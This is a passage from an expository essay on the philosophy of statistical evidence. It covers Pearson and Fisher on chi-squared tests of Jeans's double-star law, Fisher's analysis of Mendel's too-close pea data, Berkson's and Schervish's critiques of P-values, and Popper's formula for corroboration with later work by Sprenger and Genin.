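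Many such rivals fit the 83 double stars. If the exponent in Jeans's law were 1.5 instead of 2, P would be 0.16, and if it were 2.5, P would be 0.12. A test at the 0.05 level would keep both laws and every law in between. An exponent of 1.95 fits very slightly better than Jeans's 2. Fisher (1925) had given a similar example in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, where two formulae for the spread of a correlation coefficient both fitted 1,300 experimental values. He estimated that telling the formulae apart with any certainty would take about 6,000 values.

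Pearson replied that he had meant his test to show whether a curve described the observations reasonably well, never to find the truth. He called a fitted curve a "graduation", a mathematical description that sums up many observations in a few constants, as an actuary's life table does. If a normal curve fitted a sample, Pearson would not conclude that the population was normal, because he had "never found a normal curve fit anything if there are enough observations". He regarded the laws of nature as mental constructs, which scientists replace when they find a better description.

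Fisher thought this would surprise anyone who knew Pearson's writings, since Pearson had used the same test to judge theories of heredity. Fisher held that tests interest scientists only because they can reject hypotheses that the data contradict. He agreed with Buchanan-Wollaston that tests of hypotheses are "never capable of establishing them as certainly true", and called it a logical fallacy to think a hypothesis is proved merely because the available facts do not contradict it.

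### Can tests reject hypotheses but never establish them?

In his second letter, Pearson accused both men of a fallacy of their own. He argued that if a hypothesis is false, its reverse must be true, so tests cannot show hypotheses to be false without ever showing one to be true.

Pearson was right that rejecting a hypothesis means asserting its negation. Someone with good grounds for rejecting the normal curve can say that the population is not normal. But "not normal" covers every other distribution, including some so close to the normal curve that no feasible sample could distinguish them from it. It assigns no probability to any set of data, so it is not a model, and a tester cannot calculate P for it. To establish Jeans's law by rejecting its negation, an astronomer would have to rule out an exponent of 1.95, then 1.99, then 1.999, and so on without end.

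So Fisher's position is consistent, as long as the hypothesis's negation is a vast class of this kind. Pearson's objection works when only a few models are possible. If a coin must either be fair or land heads 60% of the time, we establish that it is fair as firmly as we reject the 60% model.

Pearson avoided the problem by refusing to call a hypothesis false unless P is exactly zero, which happens only when the data include something the hypothesis rules out. On this view, even the full catalogue of 116 orbits, with P below 0.0000005, shows only that Jeans's law describes those orbits badly. Pearson also objected to tables, like Fisher's, that encourage scientists to treat 0.05 and 0.01 as fixed boundaries. He thought the boundary between a good and a bad description depends on the material and what the scientist wants the description for.

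### Not proved and not supported

None of the three correspondents thought a good fit could prove a model, but they disagreed about whether it gives the model any support.

Pearson would not call a model true, but he counted a good fit in its favor. He said he had shown, in theory and by experiment, that a curve which fits a sample well tends to fit the population too. He therefore took a good fit to a large sample as a reason to use the curve to describe the population. Inman, who reprinted the letters, adds that Pearson often attached P to the hypothesis itself, as if P measured how well the data supported it.

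In his letter, Fisher denied only that tests can make a hypothesis certain, but Inman reads him as denying that they give the tested hypothesis any support. In 1929 Fisher had written that a test tells an investigator "what to ignore", namely every experiment without a significant result. But he did not think that all evidence was negative. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935), he proposed likelihood as a measure of rational belief for a scientist who knows the mathematical form of a population and wants to find its parameters. If we assume that eccentricities follow some power law, likelihood ranks an exponent of 2 above one of 1.5, whereas a test of Jeans's law alone gives no ranking.

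Fisher did not always follow his own rule about tests. In his textbook, he tested whether 33 families of *Gammarus*, a small crustacean, all have the same ratio of black eyes to red. Chi-squared was 35.6 on 32 degrees of freedom, so P was about 0.3. Fisher concluded that the families "agree and confirm each other" in indicating the ratio found in the total. He was treating a middling P as support for the hypothesis of a single ratio, which is the kind of conclusion he told Pearson's readers not to draw.

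### The fit at other cut-offs

Pearson used the double stars because he wanted an example of a theory that describes some data well but does badly when slightly more data are included. Besides the 83 orbits and the full catalogue, he tried cutting the data at eccentricities of 0.7 and 0.8. The table shows recalculated results for these cases and results for two lower cut-offs.

| Orbits included | Stars | Chi-squared | Degrees of freedom | P |
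|---|---|---|---|---|
| e below 0.4 | 34 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.60 |
| e below 0.5 | 58 | 1.7 | 3 | 0.64 |
| e below 0.6 | 83 | 1.7 | 4 | 0.79 |
| e below 0.7 | 89 | 20.0 | 5 | 0.001 |
| e below 0.8 | 102 | 29.3 | 6 | 0.00005 |
| All | 116 | 69 | 8 | below 0.0000005 |

Jeans's cut gives the highest P in the table. Pearson remarked that Jeans had not discussed why he cut the data at exactly 0.6. Elongated orbits are hard to detect, but that fact alone does not show where the shortage should start. Astronomers could have estimated the starting point from the way they find and measure binaries, without looking at how well the law fitted.

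Jeans could have answered the charge that he chose the cut to suit the law by saying that he took it from the 68 binaries he had studied in 1928. This would be a good defence if the 1935 catalogue contained none of those binaries, but well-observed pairs are likely to appear in both lists.

### When P is close to 1

Pearson took a P near 1 as the strongest support for a model, because the most probable set of counts under a model is approximately the one that matches the expected counts exactly. That match gives a chi-squared of 0 and a P of 1. As the counts move away from it, they become less probable and P falls. By Inman's account, Pearson would never have rejected a model because the data fitted too well.

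Fisher called it a "fallacy" to believe that a higher P verifies a hypothesis better. If the hypothesis is true, P exceeds 0.999 only once in a thousand trials, so a value that high disproves the hypothesis as definitely as a P of 0.001. He saw no reason for suspicion when P lay between 0.1 and 0.9. Buchanan-Wollaston wanted to count a result as a fit only if its chi-squared fell in a small region in the centre of the distribution. With 4 degrees of freedom the most probable chi-squared is 2, so Jeans's 83 orbits, with a chi-squared of 1.69, fit well by all three standards.

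Pearson considered the probability of the exact counts, and Fisher the probability of such a small discrepancy. Suppose a student reports 20 runs of 100 coin tosses with exactly 50 heads in every run. If the coin is fair, this is the most probable list of 20 results, and P is 1. But a fair coin gives exactly 50 heads in only about 8% of runs, and the probability of 20 such runs in a row is about 1 in 10^22. Most teachers would conclude that the student had made up the results.

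They would doubt that the tosses were independent and that the student recorded them honestly, both assumptions behind the calculation of P, but they would have no reason to doubt that the coin lands heads half the time. They would also have an alternative in mind, since a student who invents results may well write down 50 every time.

### Mendel's peas

Fisher found a real case of this kind in the founding data of genetics, which came from the experiments on garden peas that Gregor Mendel reported in 1865. Mendel proposed that a pair of factors governs each contrasting trait and that the two factors separate when the plant forms reproductive cells. *The Mendel-Fisher Controversy* (Franklin, 2019) calls this principle segregation. When one factor is dominant, crossing two hybrids should give on average three offspring with the dominant trait for every one with the recessive trait.

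In one experiment, Mendel recorded the shape and colour of 556 seeds. His theory predicts four kinds of seed in a ratio of 9:3:3:1, or 312.75, 104.25, 104.25 and 34.75 seeds. He reported 315, 101, 108 and 32. Piegorsch (1990), in *Fisher's Contributions to Genetics and Heredity*, gives a chi-squared of 0.47 on 3 degrees of freedom and a P of 0.925. The fit is close but not suspicious, since about one honest experiment in 13 would fit at least as closely.

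Chi-squared values from independent experiments can be added, and so can their degrees of freedom. Fisher (1936) did this for all of Mendel's data in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* and got 41.6 on 84 degrees of freedom, about half of what a true model gives on average. P is about 0.99997, so if the theory were true, only about 3 sets of experiments in 100,000 would fit it this well. The total can be this low even if no single fit is unusually close. If 28 experiments each had a chi-squared of 1.5 on 3 degrees of freedom, each would have an ordinary P of 0.68, but the total would be 42 on 84.

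Fisher had first become suspicious of some experiments in which Mendel's expectation was slightly wrong. Pea plants that show a dominant trait may be pure or hybrid, and the theory predicts one pure plant for every two hybrids. To tell them apart, Mendel let each plant fertilise itself and examined ten of its offspring. If any of them showed the recessive trait, he classed the parent as a hybrid. But each offspring of a hybrid has a 3/4 chance of showing the dominant trait, so all ten will show it with probability

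$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{10} \approx 0.056$$

Mendel would therefore have classed about one hybrid in 18 as pure. Among 600 plants, he should have counted about 222.5 as pure rather than 200, but he reported 201.

This count gives a P of 0.93 when tested against 200 and about 0.07 when tested against 222.5, so these plants alone would not show that anyone had altered the data. Fisher was suspicious both because the counts matched what Mendel expected rather than what his method should have produced, and because the rest of the data also fitted too well.

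Fisher concluded that someone had probably adjusted the data, but he did not blame Mendel. He suggested that Mendel might have been "deceived by some assistant who knew too well what was expected". As an undergraduate in 1911, Fisher had thought of a more innocent explanation, that Mendel unconsciously classified doubtful plants in the way that favoured his hypothesis.

The statistician A. W. F. Edwards corrected the chi-squared total to about 41.95 in 1986, which hardly changes P. Others argued that chi-squared behaves differently with data of this form. Piegorsch judged that the agreement was less extreme in light of these arguments but still unusually close, and he considered its origin unresolved. The pea geneticist Noel Ellis and his collaborators have since published a paper meant to dispel the remaining doubts about Mendel's honesty.

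The dispute does not threaten Mendel's laws, because other biologists easily replicated his findings after 1900. The extreme P is evidence against the combination of the laws with independent, unbiased counting. Fisher's textbook remark about disproof is correct only if "the hypothesis" includes all of these assumptions. The case is a bigger problem for Pearson's reading. Pearson's friend W. F. R. Weldon noticed in 1902 how "wonderfully consistent" Mendel's results were with the theory. If support rose with P, this closeness would count in the theory's favour, when it is actually the reason to trust the results less.

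### Berkson's middling P-values

Joseph Berkson, an American physician and statistician, attacked Fisher's position for a different reason. He thought scientists mostly look for evidence in favour of things, and that tests of significance should be able to provide it. In *Null points*, Sterne (2003) recalls Berkson's example that people who find a body say someone has been murdered, rather than offering evidence against the null hypothesis that no one is dead.

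Berkson (1942), in *Tests of significance considered as evidence*, argued that an event's rarity under a hypothesis is evidence against the hypothesis only if some plausible alternative would make the event relatively frequent. He took an event that is frequent under the hypothesis as prima facie evidence for it. A middling P is such an event, since a true model gives a P between 0.2 and 0.8 about 60% of the time. A middling P from a comparison of two averages is therefore positive evidence that the averages are about equal.

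Berkson added that this evidence may be weak or strong, depending partly on the size of the sample. He described a physician who tries to judge the sex of a fetus, first in a small series of cases and then in a large one. Sterne calculates the odds of a correct judgement as 1.5 in the small series (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 5.32) and 1.02 in the large one (0.90 to 1.15). (A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples.) These figures match 6 correct judgements out of 10 and about 505 out of 1,000, for which P is about 0.75 and 0.78 respectively.

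The two values of P are nearly equal, but the evidence is very different. After 10 judgements, the physician could plausibly be right anywhere from 30% to 84% of the time. After 1,000, the range is about 47% to 54%. Sterne accepts most of Berkson's conclusion about the large series, but points out that the physician could still be doing slightly better or worse than chance.

Berkson's rule for middling results also leaves out the comparison he demanded for rare ones. By his own reasoning about rare events, a result's frequency under one hypothesis should matter only relative to its frequency under the alternatives. A physician who guesses will get 4, 5 or 6 right out of 10 about 66% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy will do so about 56% of the time. This result is frequent under either hypothesis, so it is hardly evidence for one over the other.

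Thompson (2006), in *Critique of p-Values*, makes this comparison by calculating two P-values, the second with the hypothesis and the alternative exchanged. He counts the data as evidence for one of them if its own P is at least moderately large and the other's P is small. For 6 correct out of 10, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is 0.38, and the probability that a physician who is right 60% of the time would do no better is 0.62. Neither is small, so the data are not evidence for either hypothesis. For 505 correct out of 1,000, the first probability is 0.39 and the second is less than one in a hundred million. This is strong evidence that the physician is guessing rather than 60% accurate, and it comes from the second P, which Berkson's account omitted.

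Fisher (1943) defended his tests in *Note on Dr. Berkson's Criticism of Tests of Significance*, and Berkson published a rejoinder the same year, *Experience with Tests of Significance*. They did not agree on what middling P values mean. Goodman (2003), in *The P-value, devalued*, credits Berkson with treating evidence as positive and relative, but finds his critique "frustratingly incomplete" because it offers no real alternative to P. According to Sterne, contributors to medical journals have been struggling since the 1970s against the habit Berkson defended, of reading a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. Their objection is clearly right for small studies.

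### Why P cannot measure support

Even with a large sample, P is a flawed measure of support, because it can support a claim more strongly than it supports something the claim implies. Any evidence that a traveller is in Paris should support the claim that the traveller is in France at least as strongly, because being in Paris implies being in France. Schervish (1996), in *P Values*, calls a measure coherent if it always meets this condition, and proves that P is not coherent.

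His example uses a single measurement, x = 2.18, from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. Consider first the hypothesis that the mean lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The standard test uses the distance from x to the midpoint of this interval, and P is the probability of a measurement at least that far from the midpoint when the true mean is at one end of the interval. (Both ends give the same answer.) The midpoint is 0, so if the mean is 0.5, P is the probability of a measurement above 2.18 or below −2.18:

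$$0.0465 + 0.0037 = 0.0502$$

Now widen the interval to run from −0.82 to 0.52. The midpoint moves to −0.15, which puts x further from it, at a distance of 2.33. If the mean is 0.52, P is the probability of a measurement above 2.18 or below −2.48:

$$0.0485 + 0.0013 = 0.0498$$

The second hypothesis allows every mean the first allows and some others, yet it has the lower P. A tester using the 0.05 level will reject the claim that the mean is in the wider interval but keep the claim that it is in the narrower one.

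The difference here is tiny, but Schervish also cites an American employment discrimination case in which it was larger. A statistician had to explain to the judge why one test gave a P of 0.037 and another gave 0.074. The first tested a one-sided hypothesis, which only sets a limit on a quantity, and the second tested the hypothesis that the quantity is exactly at that limit. The second hypothesis implies the first, but its P is twice as large.

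Jeans's law for double stars implies a vaguer law, that the number of orbits with eccentricity below e grows as some power of e. The power that best fits the 83 orbits is about 1.97, and using it lowers chi-squared from 1.69 to 1.67. But estimating the power uses up a degree of freedom, so P drops from 0.79 to 0.64. If P measured support, the data would support Jeans's law better than the vaguer law, even though the vaguer law must be true if Jeans's is.

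Greenland (2023), in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, replies that Schervish's result depends on using a P-value from a test designed to make good decisions over many samples. If we instead calculate P from the distance between x and the nearest mean that the hypothesis allows, the narrower interval has a P of 0.093 and the wider one 0.097, which is the right order. This does not fix the double-star example, where the discrepancies are already in the right order and the lost degree of freedom causes the reversal.

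Greenland claims only that P measures compatibility, not support. One toss that lands heads is highly compatible with a fair coin, but it is hardly evidence that the coin is fair. If a clinical trial finds no difference between two treatments, the result is perfectly compatible with the treatments being equally good, and also with someone having altered the data to hide a difference.

Schervish considered the P-value for an interval of possible means, calculated from the mean in the interval nearest to x. He found it coherent but of little use as a measure of support, because it takes its maximum value for every interval that contains x. When x is 2.18, the claim that the mean lies between 2.17 and 2.19 has a P-value of 1, and so does the claim that it lies between −100 and 100.

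## Popper: refutation by rule, corroboration by severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper agreed with Fisher that no test can establish a hypothesis, but thought a hypothesis that survives a serious attempt to refute it earns some credit, which he called corroboration. In a 1934 book, he tried to explain how scientists can refute a statement about probabilities. In three notes published between 1954 and 1958, he proposed a formula for how well a hypothesis has stood up to its tests.

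### Why no result contradicts a probability

Popper counted a theory as scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, no number of observations can verify a universal law, but one genuine exception falsifies it. The law of conservation of energy, for example, rules out perpetual motion machines, so a single working one would refute it.

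Statements about probability don't work like this. A thousand heads in a row would not contradict the hypothesis that a coin is fair, because a fair coin can produce them, and is almost certain to do so eventually if tossed forever. Many such runs would not contradict it either, because together they are just a longer improbable series, which the hypothesis also allows. The hypothesis does imply that both heads and tails will keep turning up, but it sets no limit on the wait, so nobody can refute that either.

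Popper saw that if physicists may appeal to any improbable event, they can explain any regularity as luck. If particles move at random, there is a tiny probability that all the particles in a region will, for some period, move as the law of gravity requires. If the universe lasts long enough, such a period is almost certain to occur, and we might be living in one. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued similarly in 1928 that a universe that had run down would almost certainly wind itself up again by accident. Popper considered such explanations worthless because they work equally well for everything.

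### A rule about reproducible effects

Popper's remedy was a methodological decision never to explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. Improbable events may still happen. For example, all the molecules of a gas might briefly crowd into one half of their container, but a physicist who saw this could not reproduce it, and so could never find out whether the observation was a mistake. But if physicists can produce a deviation at will, they must give up the hypothesis that makes it so improbable.

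This seems to require a cutoff for how improbable is too improbable. Popper replied that the choice of cutoff hardly matters when an effect is the sum of a vast number of small events, as gas pressure is. Using coin tosses in place of molecules, suppose we rule out any deviation from one half in the share of heads that a fair coin would match or exceed less than once in 1,000 series. In a series of 10^20 tosses, the share may then differ from one half by up to about 1.6 × 10^−10. Changing the cutoff to once in a billion raises that limit to about 3.1 × 10^−10, and no pressure gauge would register the difference.

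In 100 tosses, the same change moves the limit from about 16 heads either side of 50 to about 30 either side. Popper's reply therefore works for gases but gives little guidance about 83 double stars. He later conceded that less extreme cases need very subtle statistical methods, and in 1972 he welcomed Gillies's falsifying rule as an important contribution.

Jeans found the shortage of elongated orbits in both 1928 and 1935, so the effect looks reproducible, but his two lists probably share many binaries. Finding the same shortage in a survey of new binaries would be a better repetition. It would refute Jeans's law as a description of the orbits astronomers record, whatever causes the shortage.

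Under Popper's rule, scientists must accept that an effect is real before they can use it to refute a theory. Popper called the claim they accept a falsifying hypothesis. Mayo (2018) gives an example from biology in *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*. Biologists used to believe that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid. Stanley Prusiner, who studied a group of fatal brain diseases, kept getting infectious preparations that contained protein but no nucleic acid, and at first he thought he had made a mistake. But methods that kill viruses and bacteria did not stop the infection, while substances that destroy proteins did. Biologists gave up the old belief when they accepted the general claim that a protein alone can be infectious, not because of any single preparation.

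### A formula for corroboration

Popper's formula starts from the idea that a hypothesis h gains more from a report e the more it raises the probability of e. He called the following quantity the explanatory power of h:

$$E = \frac{\Pr(e \mid h) - \Pr(e)}{\Pr(e \mid h) + \Pr(e)}$$

Here Pr(e | h) is the probability of the report if h is true, or the likelihood of h, and Pr(e) is the probability of the report when nobody assumes h. E is −1 if h rules the report out, 0 if h makes no difference to it, and close to 1 if h makes it far more probable than it would otherwise be. The degree of corroboration has a slightly different denominator:

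$$C = \frac{\Pr(e \mid h) - \Pr(e)}{\Pr(e \mid h) - \Pr(eh) + \Pr(e)}$$

Pr(eh) is the probability that e and h are both true. Popper thought that universal laws and exact statistical hypotheses have probability zero. For these, Pr(eh) is also zero, so C equals E.

He illustrated C with the hypothesis that the next throw of a die will be a six. Each report in the table follows from that hypothesis, so the hypothesis has a likelihood of 1 on every report.

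| Report about the throw | Pr(e) | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a 5 or a 6 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| It is even | 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| It is not a 2 | 5/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The three reports would be equally favourable by likelihood alone, although the last one hardly narrows down the result. Popper concluded that corroboration cannot be a probability either. Learning that the throw is even raises the probability of "six" from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not a six" from 5/6 to 2/3. The report therefore supports "six" and counts against "not a six", even though "not a six" is still twice as probable.

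He made the same point with a puzzle about a coin. Before seeing any tosses, someone might give heads on the next toss a probability of 1/2. After a million tosses with almost exactly half heads, the probability is still 1/2, so the tosses seem irrelevant. Popper answered that they are evidence about the hypothesis that the coin is fair, not about the next toss.

To measure this evidence, Popper considered a report that the share of heads lies within δ of one half. To calculate Pr(e), he treated every possible number of heads as equally probable, which gives about 2δ. He then compared two reports that give the fair coin the same likelihood.

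| Tosses | Reported share of heads | Likelihood | Pr(e) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 ± 0.00135 | 0.9930 | 0.0027 | 0.9946 |
| 100 | 0.5 ± 0.135 | 0.9930 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Popper printed 0.7606 for the second value of E, but his formula gives (0.993 − 0.27)/(0.993 + 0.27), or about 0.57. The printed figure comes from using 0.135 for Pr(e) instead of 0.27, so he probably forgot to double δ. The correction helps his case because it widens the gap between the two reports.

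E also differs between the two series in Berkson's physician example, which had nearly the same P. For the hypothesis that the physician is guessing, E is 0.39 for 6 correct judgements out of 10 and 0.92 for about 505 out of 1,000.

### The alternative inside the formula

Let B be the ratio Pr(e | h)/Pr(e). Dividing the top and bottom of Popper's first formula by Pr(e) gives

$$E = \frac{B - 1}{B + 1}$$

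So E is a likelihood ratio on a different scale. B is about 368 for the million tosses and 3.7 for the hundred. Pr(e) comes from the other model in the ratio, a flat distribution over the possible numbers of heads. We would get this distribution from a coin whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Popper thought of Pr(e) as a measure of how imprecise the report is, and did not present the flat distribution as a rival to the fair coin. But we cannot calculate Pr(e) from the fair-coin hypothesis, and a different choice of Pr(e) gives a different E.

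Popper wrote that a full record of the tosses, in order, has an E of 0 whether it contains only heads or half heads and half tails, because the fair-coin hypothesis makes all sequences equally probable. This is correct only if Pr(e) also makes all sequences equally probable, in which case we are comparing the fair-coin hypothesis with itself. If we instead keep the flat distribution over the number of heads, a record of 100 tosses with 50 heads has an E of 0.78, and a record of 100 heads has an E of almost exactly −1.

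E for the double stars depends just as heavily on how we calculate Pr(e). There are about 2.2 million ways to divide 83 stars among the five bands. If we treat them all as equally probable, Jeans's law makes the observed counts about 233 times more probable than this flat distribution does (B is about 233), and E is 0.99. But the flat distribution gives the same weight to divisions that no astronomer would expect, such as those with most of the stars in nearly circular orbits. If we instead average Pr(e) over power laws like Jeans's, with exponents spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5, B is only about 1.8 and E drops to about 0.28.

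### Sincere attempts at refutation

Popper allowed C to count as a degree of corroboration only if e reports sincere attempts to overthrow the hypothesis with the severest tests available. Otherwise, he warned, nothing is easier than selecting statistical evidence that favours it. The formula does not reflect how Jeans chose his cut at 0.6, so even an E of 0.99 would not have persuaded Popper that the 83 orbits corroborate Jeans's law.

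Popper took his model of a sincere test from physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was impressed that Einstein's theory predicted the bending of light by massive bodies, which was highly improbable under the older physics, and would have been refuted if Arthur Eddington had not observed it in 1919. He thought that psychoanalysts, by contrast, could explain any human behaviour. He therefore wanted scientists to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

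Popper admitted that no formula can capture sincerity, and Mayo describes his followers' attempts to find something easier to check. One was to count only data that nobody had when the hypothesis was proposed. This would exclude the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew about long before Einstein explained it but which is still strong evidence for his theory. Popper came to prefer data that no other existing hypothesis predicts. The philosopher John Worrall objected that the first hypothesis to explain some data would then always count as better tested than later ones. He proposed excluding data that the scientist used to construct the hypothesis.

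On Worrall's proposal, the verdict on Jeans depends on what Jeans's hypothesis was. Jeans derived the e² law from the theory of gases, without using any orbits. But if the hypothesis is that the law holds up to an eccentricity of 0.6, he probably did use orbits to construct it. Mayo considers Worrall's idea the most promising of the three, but too vague as it stands.

### How Popper differs from Fisher

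Fisher and Popper both saw experiments as attempts to disprove a hypothesis. Popper required a reproducible deviation before rejecting one. Fisher rejected a hypothesis when P was small, but he too wanted more than an isolated significant result before accepting that an effect was real. Mayo thinks Popper based his early rules for rejection on Fisher's, though Popper seldom cited Fisher.

Fisher and Popper differed more over what passing a test shows about a hypothesis. Fisher's stated view was that it shows only that the test has not contradicted the hypothesis. Popper thought that passing could corroborate the hypothesis, and his formula, unlike the P value, gives more weight to a precise result from a large sample.

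Neither of them asked the tester to name an alternative. But Popper's formula, unlike P, requires a value for Pr(e), so anyone calculating corroboration has to say how probable the results would be without the hypothesis.

Fisher sometimes allowed likelihood to guide belief. Popper gave exact hypotheses a probability of zero both before and after a test, so passing cannot make one more probable. He wrote that C measures how reasonable it is to accept a guess tentatively, not how reasonable it is to believe it true. This is not entirely consistent with an earlier passage in the same note, where he allowed C to express the rationality of our belief in h, provided that the tests were sincere.

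### Can a formula reward boldness?

Popper wanted corroboration to favour hypotheses that predict the data well, but also bold hypotheses, which are highly informative and therefore improbable before the data are seen. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, argues that no measure of the kind Popper proposed can do both.

Popper's own measure of corroboration, C, can give a bold hypothesis a lower score than a cautious one that fits the data equally well. Suppose a cautious hypothesis has a probability of 0.4 and a bold one, incompatible with it, has a probability of 0.1. Each gives the data a probability of 0.9, and the remaining possibilities give them 0.1, so the overall probability of the data, Pr(e), is 0.5. C is then 0.38 for the cautious hypothesis and 0.31 for the bold one.

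Sprenger's first result shows that changing the formula would not help. He assumes that corroboration depends only on Pr(e | h), Pr(e) and Pr(h). He also assumes that one of two incompatible hypotheses is better corroborated if it predicts the data at least as well as the other and its negation predicts them worse than the other's negation does. In the example, the data have a probability of 0.23 if the cautious hypothesis is false and 0.46 if the bold one is false, because ruling out the bold hypothesis leaves the cautious one to predict them. The cautious hypothesis must therefore score higher. The same happens whenever two incompatible hypotheses predict the data equally well and better than the remaining possibilities do.

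The second result uses two other assumptions, that completely irrelevant data should not change the score and that attaching an untested claim to a hypothesis should not raise it. An interference pattern corroborates the wave theory of light, for instance, but the wave theory combined with the claim that the chicken came before the egg should not score higher than the wave theory alone. Adding irrelevant data multiplies Pr(e | h) and Pr(e) by the same factor, so for a given Pr(h) the score can depend only on their ratio. If a bold hypothesis ever outscored a cautious one that predicted the data equally well, we could rescale the example until both hypotheses implied the data. But then the bold hypothesis could be the cautious one with an irrelevant claim attached, and the second assumption would rule out its higher score.

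Both results compare hypotheses that give the data the same probability, but bold hypotheses often make sharper predictions. In Popper's example of a million tosses, one hypothesis could be that the chance of heads is exactly 0.5, and a vaguer one that it is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If the vaguer hypothesis treats all the values in its range as equally likely, it gives the report of 0.5 ± 0.00135 a probability of only 0.0135, against 0.9930 for the exact one. C is then about 0.80 for the vaguer hypothesis and 0.99 for the exact one. The bolder hypothesis has the higher C here only because it predicted the result better.

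However, C ranks the claim that the chance of heads is exactly 0.5 above the claim that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, even though the first implies the second. Schervish rejected P as a measure of support because it does the same. Popper would have accepted the ranking, since he held that a more specific hypothesis can undergo harder tests. But the ranking means that a higher C is not a reason to think one hypothesis more likely to be true than another.

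Sprenger considers several solutions and prefers to measure corroboration against specific alternatives, perhaps against whichever performs best. He argues that if a coin lands heads in 53% of tosses, our assessment of the hypothesis that it is fair should not depend on how badly the hypothesis that it nearly always lands heads predicts this result. It does depend on this under a flat distribution over the possible biases, because Pr(e) averages over all of them.

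### Is corroboration induction under another name?

Popper denied that science uses induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, yet his formula gives results very similar to those of an old inductive rule. If a universal law has passed n severe tests, and Pr(e) again comes from the flat distribution, C is n/(n + 2). Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that a law with this record would pass its next test with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 98 successes, C is 0.98 and Laplace's probability is 0.99. Popper noticed the resemblance but said that C only measures how the law has performed so far. He also denied that scientists get closer to certainty by eliminating hypotheses, because infinitely many always remain.

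The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in *Rational Prediction* (1981) that this left Popper with a dilemma. Either science relies on induction after all, or it can predict nothing. Salmon reasoned that reports of observations refer to the past, so a law that nobody has yet refuted gives no basis for rational prediction (quoted in the blog post *Salmon on rational prediction*, Conjectures and Refutations, 2020). John Watkins replied that science can provide such a basis without induction, and Popper endorsed his reply.

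An engineer who builds a bridge using a well-corroborated theory expects the theory to keep working. If its past tests are a reason to expect this, corroboration supports an inductive inference. If they are not, the engineer has no more reason to choose that theory than an untested one. Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, concludes that Popper's project was bound to fail because science cannot do without induction.

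Mayo finds the same difficulty in the tests themselves. Calling a test severe is a claim about its reliability, which Popper could not justify by deduction. Even refutation requires scientists to accept a falsifying hypothesis, which goes beyond what they have observed. Popper did not mind if others called corroboration by severe tests "induction", and Mayo does. Calling it induction seems better for anyone who wants a passed test to count as evidence, since a hypothesis's past performance is evidence only if it bears on how the hypothesis will perform in future.

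### Refutable but not verifiable

Popper cared more about whether scientists could refute a hypothesis than about whether they had done so. In *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, Genin defines falsifiability precisely for statistics. A hypothesis is falsifiable if, for any error probability we choose, there is a test whose probability of rejecting the hypothesis never exceeds that limit at any sample size when the hypothesis is true, and approaches 1 as the sample grows when it is false. A hypothesis is verifiable if its negation is falsifiable.

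The hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair is falsifiable in this sense. With a limit of 0.05, we can reject it if the share of heads in n tosses differs from one half by more than √(1.845/n). This margin is about 0.136 for 100 tosses, 0.0136 for 10,000 and 0.00136 for a million. A fair coin exceeds it less than 5% of the time at every sample size. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time exceeds it in less than 1% of series of 100 tosses, about 24% of series of 10,000, and practically every series of a million. A coin with any other bias, however small, will also exceed the margin given enough tosses.

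No test can verify that the coin is exactly fair. Suppose a test uses a million tosses and classifies a fair coin as exactly fair 95% of the time. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.50001 produces almost the same distribution of results, so the test will wrongly classify it as exactly fair at least 94% of the time. A large enough sample would detect this bias, but there would always be a smaller bias that it could not reliably detect.

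Genin proves that, under weak assumptions about the data, the falsifiable hypotheses are exactly the closed sets of probability distributions. A set is closed if no sequence of distributions inside it closes in on a distribution outside it. Two distributions are close, roughly speaking, if they give similar probabilities to every event that a practical test could use. The set that contains only the fair coin is closed, because the only sequence in it repeats the fair coin. The set of all biased coins is not closed, because coins with heads probabilities of 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on close in on the fair coin. We can therefore verify that a coin is biased by refuting "exactly fair", but we can't verify "exactly fair", because that would require refuting "biased".

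A less exact claim can be verifiable. The coins whose chance of heads is at most 0.49 or at least 0.51 form a closed set, so we can falsify the claim that the coin is one of them. Doing so verifies that its chance of heads is within 0.01 of one half. Similarly, if we assume that eccentricities follow some power law, we could use more orbits to verify that the exponent is between 1.9 and 2.1, though not that it is exactly 2.

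Genin adds a requirement that suits Popper's emphasis on reproducible effects. If a hypothesis is false, a repetition with a larger sample should not be much less likely to reject it. Many standard tests fail this requirement. With five tosses, a one-sided test for excess heads at the 0.05 level can reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair only if all five land heads. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time does this in about 7.8% of series. With six tosses, the test requires six heads, which the same coin produces in only about 4.7% of series. Genin proves that every falsifiable hypothesis has some test whose probability of a correct rejection never drops by more than a chosen small amount as the sample grows.

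Genin also uses such tests to describe how a scientist might learn by conjecture and refutation. A scientist who wants to know which polynomial relates two quantities first tries a straight line, then a parabola if the data refute the line, then a cubic, and so on, always adopting the simplest curve that has not been refuted. If the true curve is a polynomial, the probability of adopting one of the right degree approaches 1 as the data accumulate, although no sample size guarantees a low probability of error. Unlike Popper, he is happy to call the result an induction.

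## Likelihood: support as a comparison between models

Likelihoodists make explicit the rival model that is implicit in Popper's Pr(e), and they drop the rest of his formula. Under their law of likelihood, data support one hypothesis over another if the data are more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of that support. Ian Hacking stated the law in 1965, A. W. F. Edwards built a system of inference on likelihood in 1972, and Richard Royall defended the law at length in *Statistical Evidence* (1997).

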